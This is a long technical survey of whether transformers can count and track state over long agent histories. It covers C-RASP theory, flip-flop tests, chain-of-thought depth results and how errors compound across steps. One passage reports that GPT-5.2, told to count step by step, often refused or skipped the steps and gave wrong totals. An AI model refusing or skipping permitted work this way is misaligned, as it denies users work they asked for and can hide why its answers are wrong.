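| Language | LSTM | Transformer, absolute positions | Transformer, relative positions | Transformer, no position encoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| two kinds of brackets, mixed freely | 100.0 | 63.3 | 3.8 | 93.0 |
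| logical expressions | 99.7 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 99.8 |
| equal blocks of *a*, *b* and *c* | 97.8 | 5.3 | 22.0 | 100.0 |

A position encoding gives the network each token's position in the text. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that the models with encodings failed because the longer strings contained positions that did not occur in training. The models without encodings got information about order only from a mask that blocks each position from attending to later ones, and they generalized much better.

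*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) tested a more basic skill, counting more items than were in the model's training sequences. Someone who can count 50 apples and knows that 51 comes after 50 can also count 51 apples. Chang and Bisk trained transformers of one, two and four layers on sequences of up to 50 items and tested them on sequences of up to 100. Adding the list of numbers up to 100 to the training data taught the models to recite the list, but none gave a correct count above 50.

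The researchers then had the model count from a given number. After "31", for example, it had to continue with 32, 33 and so on. The training sequences therefore covered every number up to 100, but none had more than 50 items. A four-layer model with rotary encoding, which many current language models use, reached 98.9 percent on longer sequences, while no model with another encoding got above 84 percent. These figures are the best of five runs. The rotary model failed when the test sequences were four times as long as those in training. Single-layer LSTMs succeeded on every counting task.

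A small transformer that counts perfectly up to 50 may have learned a method that works only up to 50. Today's large language models are much bigger than these models and see far longer texts in training, but few of those texts are likely to contain an exact running total of spending over hundreds of purchases.

### A language for what transformers can count

The early results formed a puzzling pattern, because transformers generalized on some fairly complex languages and failed on very simple ones. C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang defined, explains much of it. It is a small programming language whose programs one can convert into ordinary transformers. At each position *i*, a program can count the positions up to *i* that have some property, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and" and "not". The budget takes two lines:

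- Spent(*i*) = 180 × (monitors up to *i*) + 160 × (chairs up to *i*) + 190 × (printers up to *i*)
- Allowed(*i*) = Spent(*i*) ≤ 500

The property can also be the result of an earlier line, which makes nested counts possible. For example, an agent may have to make sure that it never returns more goods than it has ordered. This program adapts one that Yang and Chiang wrote for brackets:

- Violation(*i*) = (returns up to *i*) > (orders up to *i*)
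- Valid(*i*) = (violations up to *i*) = 0

C-RASP can only compare counts taken at the same position. This is a problem for the freeze, though not for the budget. A freeze is on if a notice began one at some position *j* and no notice has ended it since. To check this, C-RASP would have to test whether the number of "freeze ends" notices up to *j* equals the number up to the present position *i*, and it has no instruction for that comparison. The meter has the same problem, because it compares the current sum with an earlier one.

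In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that no C-RASP program can follow the latest notice if irrelevant symbols may come after it. They also proved that none can compute parity, which is whether an event has occurred an even or odd number of times. Both tasks are in TC0.

They also connected C-RASP to length generalization, which means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in training. Their theorem concerns an idealized learner that is given the correct answers for all inputs up to half its maximum length. The learner picks a transformer that fits those answers and is nearly the simplest one that does, as measured by properties such as the number of layers and the size of the weights. If the rule behind the answers has a C-RASP program, the learner will be right on all inputs up to the maximum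 length, provided that maximum is large enough. The theorem doesn't specify how large the maximum must be, and ordinary training only resembles what the idealized learner does.

The prediction held in experiments on 17 languages from the 2020 study, all of which finite automata can recognize. Huang and colleagues found programs for 13 of them, some of which make limited use of positions. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalized to 150 symbols on those 13 languages but failed to on the other four, for which no program exists.

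Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found an algorithm that decides for any finite automaton whether its language has a C-RASP program. They tested whether having such a program predicts that transformers will generalize to longer strings, using 125 languages with training lengths up to 50 and test lengths up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on the languages with a program and collapsed soon after the training length on the others. The pattern held with ten times as much training data, and also in a second set of 50 languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

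The successes somewhat overstate how well a typical run does. For each language, the main result comes from the best run among those that were already perfect at the training lengths, and the search tried up to 1,000 random starting points. This selection makes the failures more convincing, since even the best runs failed. But the models were small, had no position encodings and learned only one language each. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out large language models, whose results also depend on the prompt and the training data.

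The theoretical results are favourable for the purchasing agent's spend cap. C-RASP can express every rule whose automaton never returns to a state after leaving it, and the spend cap qualifies because a spending total never goes down. It also qualifies when the agent infers the total from requests alone, though the C-RASP program could then need hundreds of nested counts.

The meter probably belongs with the failures, though this is an inference from the theorem that Yang and colleagues did not test. A one-dollar credit followed by a one-dollar purchase leaves the meter at 1 whether it started at 0 or 1, so the pair erases the earlier state just as a new freeze notice does. If the reading never touches zero, the meter is a plain sum and the difficulty disappears.

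*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that for C-RASP in general, no algorithm can compute how long the training examples have to be for a transformer to generalize to longer inputs. An algorithm can compute a bound for a restricted version with only positive coefficients. The spend cap fits this restricted version because it multiplies counts by positive prices and compares the result with a fixed number.

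*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that fixed-precision transformers can express exactly this restricted version of C-RASP, although under another definition of fixed precision they can express all of it. It also explains that the restricted version can imitate the full one up to any chosen length. This fits the experience that a model can give correct answers at the lengths it trained on without having learned the general rule.

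*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) shows that C-RASP is also limited to linear conditions on counts, so it can't check whether the square of one count is at least as large as another count. Budgets and quotas usually involve only linear conditions, so this limit rarely matters for them.

### Remembering the latest notice

The freeze requires only one bit of memory, and a two-layer transformer can represent it. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, studied how well transformers learn it. A flip-flop is a device that stores one bit until something overwrites it. Their sequences used three kinds of instruction, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" has no effect, and after "read" the model has to produce the bit from the latest "write".

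Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers on sequences of 512 symbols, in which about 80 percent of the instructions were "ignore". They then tested the models on sequences with 98 percent "ignore" instructions, where the latest "write" was often far back, and with 10 percent, where the model had to pick out the latest of many writes. The models seemed perfect on ordinary sequences but made sporadic errors on both kinds of test sequence. Error counts varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random starting point. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth as many examples made no errors in any of 100 runs.

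One cause is that attention becomes diluted as the number of tokens grows. Suppose the latest notice gets 1,000 times as much weight as any other token. Among 100 tokens, it receives 91 percent of the weight, but among 10,000 it receives only 9 percent. The network can sharpen its attention, and when Liu and colleagues encouraged this during training, errors fell about tenfold. But some models then attended very sharply to the wrong notice.

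Training on the rare kinds of sequences helped far more than anything else. After training on a mixture of sparse and dense sequences, 6 of 25 models made no detectable errors. This is encouraging for developers who know what their agents' histories will look like, but the models still learned the cases they would meet rather than a general rule.

The messages that follow the notice also matter. "The freeze has begun" is trivial to read when it is the last message in the context, but harder when hundreds of search results and order confirmations come after it. Yang and colleagues inserted neutral symbols into their test sequences for a similar reason. They argue that actions that do nothing should not affect state tracking.

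Bhattamishra and colleagues tested a counter that returns to zero at each reset symbol, much like a monthly budget. Because a reset overwrites everything before it, C-RASP theory would predict that transformers struggle with this task. One-layer transformers did badly, but two-layer transformers got over 99 percent of strings right, including strings longer than those in training. So a transformer that fails to generalize perfectly can still be right nearly all the time, at least at moderate lengths.

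Flip-flops remain a standard test, and *Tasklets* (2026), a collection of small tasks for comparing network designs, includes one. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) adds an instruction that restores the previous value, as if the finance department wrote "please disregard our last notice". The agent then has to remember the notice before the latest one, and after two such messages, the one before that.

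Parity is harder for transformers than the flip-flop. An agent would need to track parity if the finance department only ever wrote "the freeze status has changed", because the freeze would then be on or off depending on whether the number of those messages was odd or even. Each new message flips the answer, but its effect on an average shrinks as the history grows. In the 2020 study, transformers got 68.7 percent of parity strings right at the training lengths and none at longer ones, while LSTMs got every string right at both.

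Making transformers larger may not solve such problems. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) compared larger transformers of fixed depth with networks that apply the same layers repeatedly. Repeating layers let networks track states over considerably longer sequences, while larger fixed-depth transformers showed no comparable gain. But the accuracy of the networks with repeated layers also fell close to chance on much longer sequences, and their best results required each operation to be a single token.

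### Many suppliers and awkward numbers

The contact limit requires many separate counts. Yehudai and colleagues studied how well a transformer can keep them as *d*, the number of components in its vector for each token, varies. If *d* is at least as large as the number of different tokens to count, each kind of token can have its own component, and averaging the vectors produces an exact histogram. If there are more kinds than components, their vectors have to overlap. With at least twice as many kinds as components, the histogram method's error on some inputs grows at least as fast as √*n*, where *n* is the length of the input.

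Another method uses far fewer components. The network attends only to messages to the supplier in question and weights them equally. If there are *c* of them, each gets a weight of 1/*c*, which a later part of the network can convert back into *c*. Yehudai and colleagues prove that this later part must grow in proportion to the length of the input to recover every possible count.

A limit of two messages requires much less precision, since the network only has to tell 1/2 from 1/3. At larger counts the weights become hard to tell apart, and those for 300 and 301 messages differ by about 0.00001. A rule with a small limit should therefore be easier to learn than one with a large limit, even though both are in TC0.

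When Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, the error grew with the number of different tokens until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Adding components, layers or attention heads delayed this failure but did not prevent it. The researchers also asked four pretrained models with two to four billion parameters for an immediate count. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse on longer lists. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training included more code, mathematics or synthetic exercises, did far better but also got worse with length. Yehudai and colleagues leave open whether the largest current models do better still.

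Chang and Bisk ran a test that resembles the contact limit more closely. The sequences mixed ten kinds of tokens, none of which appeared more than ten times, and the model had to count each kind separately. Only the total length exceeded what it had seen in training. With four layers, three of the five ways of handling positions gave perfect results. Rotary encoding, which had done best at counting past 50, reached only 52.5 percent. It favours recent tokens, which is a disadvantage when the earliest messages count as much as the latest.

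Real receipts add the problem of tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens. Chang and Bisk gave every number its own token, but a price such as 1,249.99 may be split into several. The network then has to assemble the number before adding it to the others. The theory of the spend cap assumes the number has already been assembled.

### Counts inside the network

When a model gives a wrong total, it may have lost count, or it may have the right count internally and fail to use it. Several 2026 studies examined the internals of language models and found the second failure surprisingly often.

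*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined six open-weight models while they counted the items in a list. A linear formula could read the count from the models' internal vectors at every layer. To test whether the models used this information, the study shifted the part of the vectors that represents the count at every item. In three models, the answer moved in the same direction, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift, while random shifts of the same size had little effect. In these three, information about the count accumulates across the items, and the network reads it in its middle layers before passing it to the position that produces the answer. The shift didn't change the answers of the other three models, so finding a count in a model's vectors doesn't prove that the model uses it.

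*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) attributes the error to how the network routes information to the output. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) also finds the count inside the network, but the count doesn't line up with the output matrix, which converts the final vector into a score for each possible token. Correcting only nine rows of that matrix fixed the problem. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) cites related work on counting letters, which found that the early and middle layers contain the correct count and later layers suppress it.

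Counting looks easier to fix from these findings than from the results on length generalization, because retraining a small part of the output is far easier than changing the whole architecture. But the findings come from short, clean lists of items, and a purchasing agent's history is much messier.

Models do worse when events change a state instead of adding to a total. *A minimal probe of task modeling* also gave the models a history of objects changing places. With three or more swaps, they no longer updated the state correctly, though they could still report the last swap and use the correct state when the prompt supplied it. Lee's models failed in much the same way, tending to repeat the latest rearrangement.

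### Which rules are hard?

The table compares the rules for an agent that answers in a single pass, without writing out intermediate totals. "Possible" means that a constant-depth circuit can check the rule at every length.

| Rule | Possible in one pass? | Do transformers learn it reliably? | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| total spending, from receipts | yes | best prospects, but often wrong beyond the training length | C-RASP program; tests of similar counters by Bhattamishra and colleagues and Chang and Bisk |
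| messages per supplier | yes | good for few suppliers and small limits, worse as either grows | Yehudai and colleagues; Chang and Bisk |
| total spending, from requests alone | yes for a fixed cap, but the simple method takes up to 500 rounds | unknown | theorem by Yang and colleagues, no direct test |
| meter that stops at zero | yes | probably not on longer histories | inference from the same theorem |
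| freeze or permission, from the latest notice | yes | usually right, with sporadic errors | Liu and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |
| freeze, from "status changed" messages | yes | no | parity tests by Bhattamishra and colleagues; proof by Huang and colleagues |
| approval roles that five people swap | no, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | no, longer lists need more layers | the S5 word problem and the experiments on A5 |

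## What changes when the model writes its steps down?

If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer of fixed depth can follow arbitrarily long lists of role swaps in a single pass. But an agent can write "Ana now has software and Ben has hardware" after the first swap and continue from that note. About one note per event is enough to overcome this limit, and in simplified models of a transformer, far fewer notes are not enough. Each note uses tokens, time and money. For an agent that has to know its state before every action, the total depends mainly on whether it continues from its earlier notes or works through the original records again each time.

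### Why a written token adds depth

During a pass, only later layers can use a layer's result, so a chain of dependent calculations cannot continue past the last layer. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, where the model can apply all its layers again. A 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore carry out about 60,000 layers of dependent computation, compared with 60 in a single pass.

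Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a proof in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They list a circuit's gates so that each gate comes after the gates it depends on, and the transformer writes one bit per gate. For each bit, attention looks up the gate's inputs, which are already in the text, and the feedforward network applies AND, OR or NOT. Because the transformer handles one gate at a time, *T* written tokens are enough for any circuit with *T* gates, however deep.

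Writing steps down helps only if the text contains the intermediate results. A row of dots gives the model more positions to work with in parallel, but no intermediate results to use in later steps. Li and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that models did no better when they printed dots before answering than when they answered directly.

### How many steps are enough?

The answer depends on how the number of written steps grows with *n*, the length of the history.

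A logarithmic number of steps is about ten for a history of 1,000 tokens and twenty for a million, times some constant. Li and colleagues proved that this many steps doesn't take transformers beyond TC0, at least when they store numbers in fixed-point form. If each step writes one bit, ten steps allow only 1,024 chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, find the one in which the model would have written each bit after the ones before it, and output that chain's answer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, could not identify any concrete problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help to solve.

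A linear number of steps, meaning a fixed number per input token, is enough to check any rule that a finite automaton can check, including the S5 word problem, because the model can write the automaton's new state after each event. Merrill and Sabharwal proved more generally that a transformer can reproduce *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing *t* tokens. Their construction needs attention that divides its weight evenly among the best-matching positions, and a slightly generalized form of the normalization between layers. Li and colleagues use rounded arithmetic closer to that of real models, but allow different model weights for each input length. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the usual proof as one in which the written tokens hold the machine's state and the model carries out one machine step at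 a time.

With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for that many steps would probably be impractical.

More steps continue to help beyond that point. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that increasing the number of steps from *r*(*n*) to *r*(*n*)^(1+ε) makes new problems solvable, for any ε > 0 and any reasonable *r*(*n*) that is at least *n*. So no fixed polynomial number of steps is enough for every problem. The purchasing agent's rules need only a linear number if the list of suppliers is fixed.

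### How many steps are necessary?

If TC0 ≠ NC1, a transformer needs more than a logarithmic number of steps to track role swaps. That leaves a large gap between log *n* and *n*, which researchers have closed only for simplified transformers.

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied transformers in which each attention head looks at exactly one position. They proved, without relying on any conjecture, that for every finite-automaton rule, such a transformer either can check the rule without a chain or needs a chain of length at least proportional to *n*.

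Their argument shows how a short chain misses information. Part of the input can be fixed so that it captures the attention of every head, and each written token then depends on only a few of the remaining positions. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing those positions as well determines the model's answer while many others are still free to change. But when the finance department only writes "the freeze status has changed", any further message flips the correct answer, so no chain that short can be right on every input. The same bound applies to the role swaps. A freeze announced by explicit notices and a fixed 500-dollar cap need no chain, though the cap may need many layers.

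Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers to find the parity of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when they wrote the running parity at least every third step, but not when they wrote it less often.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, simplified the transformer in another way. In their model, wherever the text is cut, information from before the cut can reach the later part only through a summary of a few bits and a few individually attended tokens. Deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros then takes at least a linear number of reasoning tokens. Parity, which Amiri and colleagues found hard, is easy in this model because one bit can carry it across the cut. A single majority gate can also decide in one step whether ones outnumber zeros. These lower bounds therefore depend on how one idealizes attention, and neither applies directly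 to a real transformer.

Tests of actual models fit the linear pattern anyway. Tomlinson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, strings of up to 101 bits and asked which digit appeared more often. Its accuracy fell to chance without reasoning but was nearly perfect with reasoning, when its token use grew about linearly with string length. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the longest strings and was still right only about three quarters of the time.

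When the researchers turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count step by step in its visible answer, it often refused or skipped the steps and gave a wrong total. So a model may not write out the steps even when told to and evidently able to follow them.

### Erasing the chain

The written steps may play no part in how the model reaches its answer. To address this possibility, He and colleagues used three theorems about a task's ceiling, the best accuracy any shallow circuit can reach. The theorems apply to every transformer with the usual limits on depth and precision, however it was trained.

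- **Necessity.** If someone replaces the finished chain with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. On the A5 word problem the ceiling is about 1/60, which is chance.
- **Depth.** No shallow computation can produce chains that closely resemble those of a model above the ceiling. The difference between the two kinds of chain, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, is at least as large as the model's lead over the ceiling. For a perfect model on A5 it is about 0.98.
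- **Locality.** When the chain ends, a shallow circuit can read the answer from the chain and the input. All the long sequential work has already taken place in the chain.

None of the theorems requires the chain to be readable or to describe the model's reasoning accurately. They also cover models that pass hidden vectors between steps instead of words, so the number of hidden steps must grow with the input too.

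He and colleagues tested the theorems on small transformers. After training with a chain, four-layer models solved the A5 problem at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent (chance is 1.7 percent). Models that learned without a chain could follow about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. A chain that recorded only every second running product also left accuracy at chance, although a single pass can in principle combine two elements.

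Accuracy also fell to chance on addition modulo 60, whose ceiling is 1. These models had learned to rely on their written steps, but models trained without them solved the same problem perfectly. A drop in accuracy after erasing a model's written steps therefore doesn't prove that the task needs them.

The researchers then described the A5 problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B was right 62 percent of the time on four rotations and 29 percent on eight. Without the chain, or with filler in its place, no model exceeded 3 percent. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any benchmark, presumably because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer.

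### Learning to write the steps

The proofs about linear chains show that suitable weights exist, but training has to find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, can teach a one-layer transformer to track states step by step, including permutations of five items.

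How well this carries over to longer histories depends on the kind of state. If only one action leads from each state to each other state, as when a duty rotates among the staff, the model can handle much longer histories than those in training. Permutations are harder because 24 of the 120 rearrangements give Ana's role to any particular person. Many events therefore look equally relevant, so attention spreads across them and the model can handle only a constant multiple of the training length. Training the model on its own chains of thought, and doubling the length in each round, removes this limit.

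Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding only correct final answers. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simplified transformer that had to follow a chain of links to its end. The reward taught it to go link by link, but only if the training data included enough examples with few steps. Without them, learning became infeasible as the chains grew longer.

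### A thousand room swaps

Lee measured how much writing out steps helps current models. Without visible reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B combined two rearrangements of five items correctly in 3 of 100 cases. When it wrote intermediate steps, it got 96 of 100 right. It made no errors in exploratory tests with 8, 16 and 32 events. It tracked the whole sequence correctly in 6 of 8 cases at 128 events, and in 1 of 4 at 256 events.

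A second experiment used longer documents. Each listed five people and their rooms, followed by 100, 300 or 1,000 lines that each said two of them had swapped rooms. The model had to say where everyone ended up, without running code or using tools, and an answer counted only if all five rooms were right. Ten models were tested on the five documents with 1,000 swaps. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 solved four, Grok 4.7 solved one, and the other four solved none. One of those four, Nemotron-3-Ultra, reached its limit of 32,768 output tokens every time without giving an answer.

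Lee then divided the work between the model and the small program with the multiplication table, which Lee calls the register. The model received 50 lines at a time and only listed who had swapped with whom, and the register combined the swaps. Lee tested seven models at this length both with the register and by reasoning alone. With the register, all seven solved all five documents, including four models that had solved none by reasoning alone. The table compares the two methods for the two models that solved all five documents both ways.

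| 1,000 swaps | Sonnet 5.5, reasoning alone | Sonnet 5.5 with register | GPT-6.1 Sol, reasoning alone | GPT-6.1 Sol with register |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| median reasoning tokens | 27,661 | 0 | 15,534 | 0 |
| median time | 136.1 s | 10.4 s | 313.5 s | 28.0 s |
| mean cost per document | $0.333 | $0.148 | $0.203 | $0.114 |

Much of the time saving comes from processing the chunks at the same time. Run one after another, the chunks would have taken Sonnet about 83 seconds and Sol about 151. Both models still wrote about eight tokens per swap to list the names.

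The register is exact only if the model reads every event correctly. Two models with 4 billion parameters misread one or two swaps in about 5,000, and each got only three of the five longest documents right. Lee trained a small add-on that reads events from the internal vectors of a 0.8B model. It read all 43,687 events correctly in each of 299 long sequences, but a repeat on another machine had an error in one sequence, so the result missed Lee's reliability target. A larger follow-up met the target, with one failure in 473 sequences. The register can also keep several possible states when a reading is uncertain. In a replay of earlier errors, this meant that no wrong state was treated as exact, but the exact state was unavailable at 74 to 99.7 percent of positions in long sequences.

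Solving five documents out of five is compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 percent, using a one-sided 95 percent confidence bound. The format never varied, and a regular expression, a simple text-matching pattern, was enough to extract the swaps. The same kind of program then solved all 15 documents, taking about a quarter of a millisecond at 1,000 swaps. An add-on that Lee trained on two formats got no final state exactly right on a third. Lee, who works at the company Attractor Dynamics, has withheld the trained add-ons and their training recipes, so outsiders can't fully repeat that part of the work.

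Free-form text was much harder. On 500 comments from software issue trackers, a specially trained 4B model identified the new value of a field 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 61.0 percent for guessing from frequencies alone. On questions about long conversations, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 94.7 percent alone and 86.0 percent with the register. An external program helps when events are easy to identify but hard to combine, and it can reduce accuracy when the events themselves are hard to identify.

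### Knowing the state at every step

Lee's documents ask one question at the end, but the purchasing agent needs its balance before every order. Suppose it handles 1,000 events and tracking takes 28 reasoning tokens per event, which is about Sonnet's rate in Lee's test. If the agent works through the whole history again after each event, the total is

28 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) = 28 × 500,500 ≈ 14 million tokens.

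If the model writes down the current state and updates it after each event, it needs 28 × 1,000 = 28,000 tokens. In general, recomputing the state takes (*n* + 1)/2 times as many tokens as carrying it forward, so the ratio grows as the history gets longer.

At Lee's rate of 10 dollars per million output tokens, recomputing the total would cost about 140 dollars, more than a quarter of the agent's 500-dollar budget. Carrying it forward would cost 28 cents. At Sonnet's speed in the same test, recomputing would take about 19 hours, and carrying the total forward would take a little over two minutes. These figures exclude reading the history, and they vary with the model. Lee's 27B model wrote 230 to 250 tokens per event on shorter lists, and at that rate recomputing would take about 120 million tokens.

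Carrying the state forward is risky because each update depends on the previous one. When Lee's add-on misread event 278 in one long sequence, the register was wrong at all 43,410 later positions. The note can also disappear, for example if the interface removes earlier thinking.

Recomputing starts over at each step, but the result isn't necessarily more accurate. An agent could therefore carry the total forward and recompute it from the receipts after every 100 events. The ten checks would add 154,000 tokens, bringing token use to 182,000, or about 1.3 percent of what recomputing every time would use. If a check disagreed with the carried total, the agent would still have to find out which was wrong.

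### Do strong models make the problem obsolete?

The theoretical barrier applies to a single pass. Three models tracked 1,000 swaps without outside help, and they got past the barrier by writing between 15,000 and 28,000 tokens per document. One could reasonably argue that the barrier no longer matters for a history of a few hundred clear events, if the model has room to reason.

Models do worse on harder tests. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on StateBench, a set of synthetic tasks in which variables change value many times. They did well when each event simply set a variable to a new value, as a freeze notice does. When events added to a variable whose total wraps around at a maximum, or swapped two variables, accuracy fell to chance on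 inputs of between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. In theory, a transformer can track the increments in one pass, so the TC0 bound can't be the only cause.

Lee repeated part of this test with a limit of 16,384 output tokens and counted how many replies reached it. The table gives results out of 30 items for inputs of about 32,000 tokens.

| Model and task | Correct by reasoning alone | Replies that reached the limit | Correct with the register | Correct with a program the model wrote |
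| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5, increments | 17 | 13 | 29 | 30 |
| Opus 5.5, swaps | 4 | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, increments | 1 | 2 | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol, swaps | 0 | 4 | 30 | 27 |

On the increments, Opus was right every time it finished, and its 13 failures all came from running out of tokens. GPT-6 Sol usually finished but was still wrong. It got only four of the increment items and one of the swap items right, even with four times the token limit and a high effort setting. Being allowed to write more steps was evidently not enough for this model, but programs it wrote solved most of the items.

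How well a model tracks a state therefore depends partly on how it is run. A developer who lowers the effort setting or caps the output to save money may remove the steps that made the model accurate. Models also differ in how much they write by default. On the 1,000-swap documents, GPT-6.2 Sol used a median of 11,289 reasoning tokens, about a quarter fewer than GPT-6.1 Sol, and got one of the five wrong. A single error is not enough to show that the shorter reasoning was the cause, but GPT-6.2 Sol got all five right when it only had to list the swaps.

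## How do errors build up over hundreds of steps?

One wrong update makes the totals that follow wrong too, so even a small error rate per step can make a running total very likely to be wrong after hundreds of steps. The error rate also depends on how much work each step takes and what else is in the context, so accuracy on a single step can be a poor guide to accuracy over a long run.

### The arithmetic of independent errors

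Suppose a model makes each update correctly with probability *p*, errors at different steps are independent, and the model never repairs an error. The probability that all *n* updates are right is then *p*ⁿ. At 99 percent accuracy per update, the chance of making 196 updates without an error is 0.99¹⁹⁶, or about 14 percent.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Over 196 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
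| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 37% | 14% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 82% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 98% | 90% | about 6,900 |
| 0.99999 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | about 69,000 |

To succeed with probability *s* over *n* steps, the model needs an accuracy of *s*^(1/*n*) per step. A 99 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps requires a per-step accuracy of about 0.99999, or one error in 100,000 steps.

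In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) drew an optimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic. With per-step accuracy *p*, the success rate falls to *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps. When *p* is close to 1, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes this number of steps about ten times larger. Improving per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent looks minor on a short test, but success then falls to 50 percent after 693 steps instead of 69.

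Establishing very high per-step accuracy takes a lot of testing. If a model makes no errors in 8,000 independent steps, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.00037 per step, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 31 percent of 1,000-step runs would contain at least one error. To establish an accuracy of 0.99999 with the same confidence, a developer would need about 300,000 steps without an error.

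*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) gives an example with current models, using terminal tasks that have six segments. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88 percent of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74 percent. The gap was wider for full runs, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 passing all six segments in 47 percent of runs and GLM-5.3-Flash in 16 percent. The per-segment averages are geometric means, so their sixth power equals the share of fully successful runs by definition, apart from rounding. This match is therefore not evidence that the segments are independent.

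### When the error rate changes along the way

The hazard at step *k*, written *h*(*k*), is the probability of a first error at that step, given no error before it. The probability of a run without errors is

(1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*n*))

This formula doesn't assume independence. It reduces to *p*ⁿ only if the hazard is the same at every step. A graph of the hazard against *k* is then flat, but it rises if later steps are riskier even for runs that have gone well so far. The difference is much harder to see in a graph of overall success, which falls in both cases.

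Errors also tend to cluster in some runs, so *p*ⁿ can underestimate how often a model completes every step correctly. In *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026), models revise a user interface over five turns. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 74.9 percent of the turns. If the turns were independent, it would have passed all five in 23.4 percent of episodes, but it did so in 37.3 percent. For GPT-5.5, the predicted rate was 8.7 percent and the actual rate was 21.3 percent. This is probably because some tasks are easier than others.

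The same mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard seem to fall even when it stays constant on every task. Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard of 10 percent per step and the other half 1 percent. The average hazard is 5.5 percent at the first step. Among runs still free of errors, it is 2.2 percent after 20 steps and 1.1 percent after 50, because nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks.

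In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) explained agents' results on research-engineering tasks by a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failure for each minute that a human would need. Ord gave up this view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve and found a declining hazard for every model. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) then proved that such data can't support the new conclusion either. Each task has only one length, so a curve fitted across tasks can't separate changes in the hazard during a task from differences between tasks.

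Zhao also tested whether the same steps are equally hard in a longer task. The model received a starting value and two lists of numbers. At each step, it had to multiply the current value by an entry from one list and add an entry from the other. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

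The longer lists in the prompt explained most of this effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. On Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens. So measuring *p* on a short task and raising it to the power *n* can overstate success on a long one. Accuracy recovered when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and presented the remaining steps as a new task. This restart removed both the used part of the lists and the model's earlier reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which removal led to the recovery.

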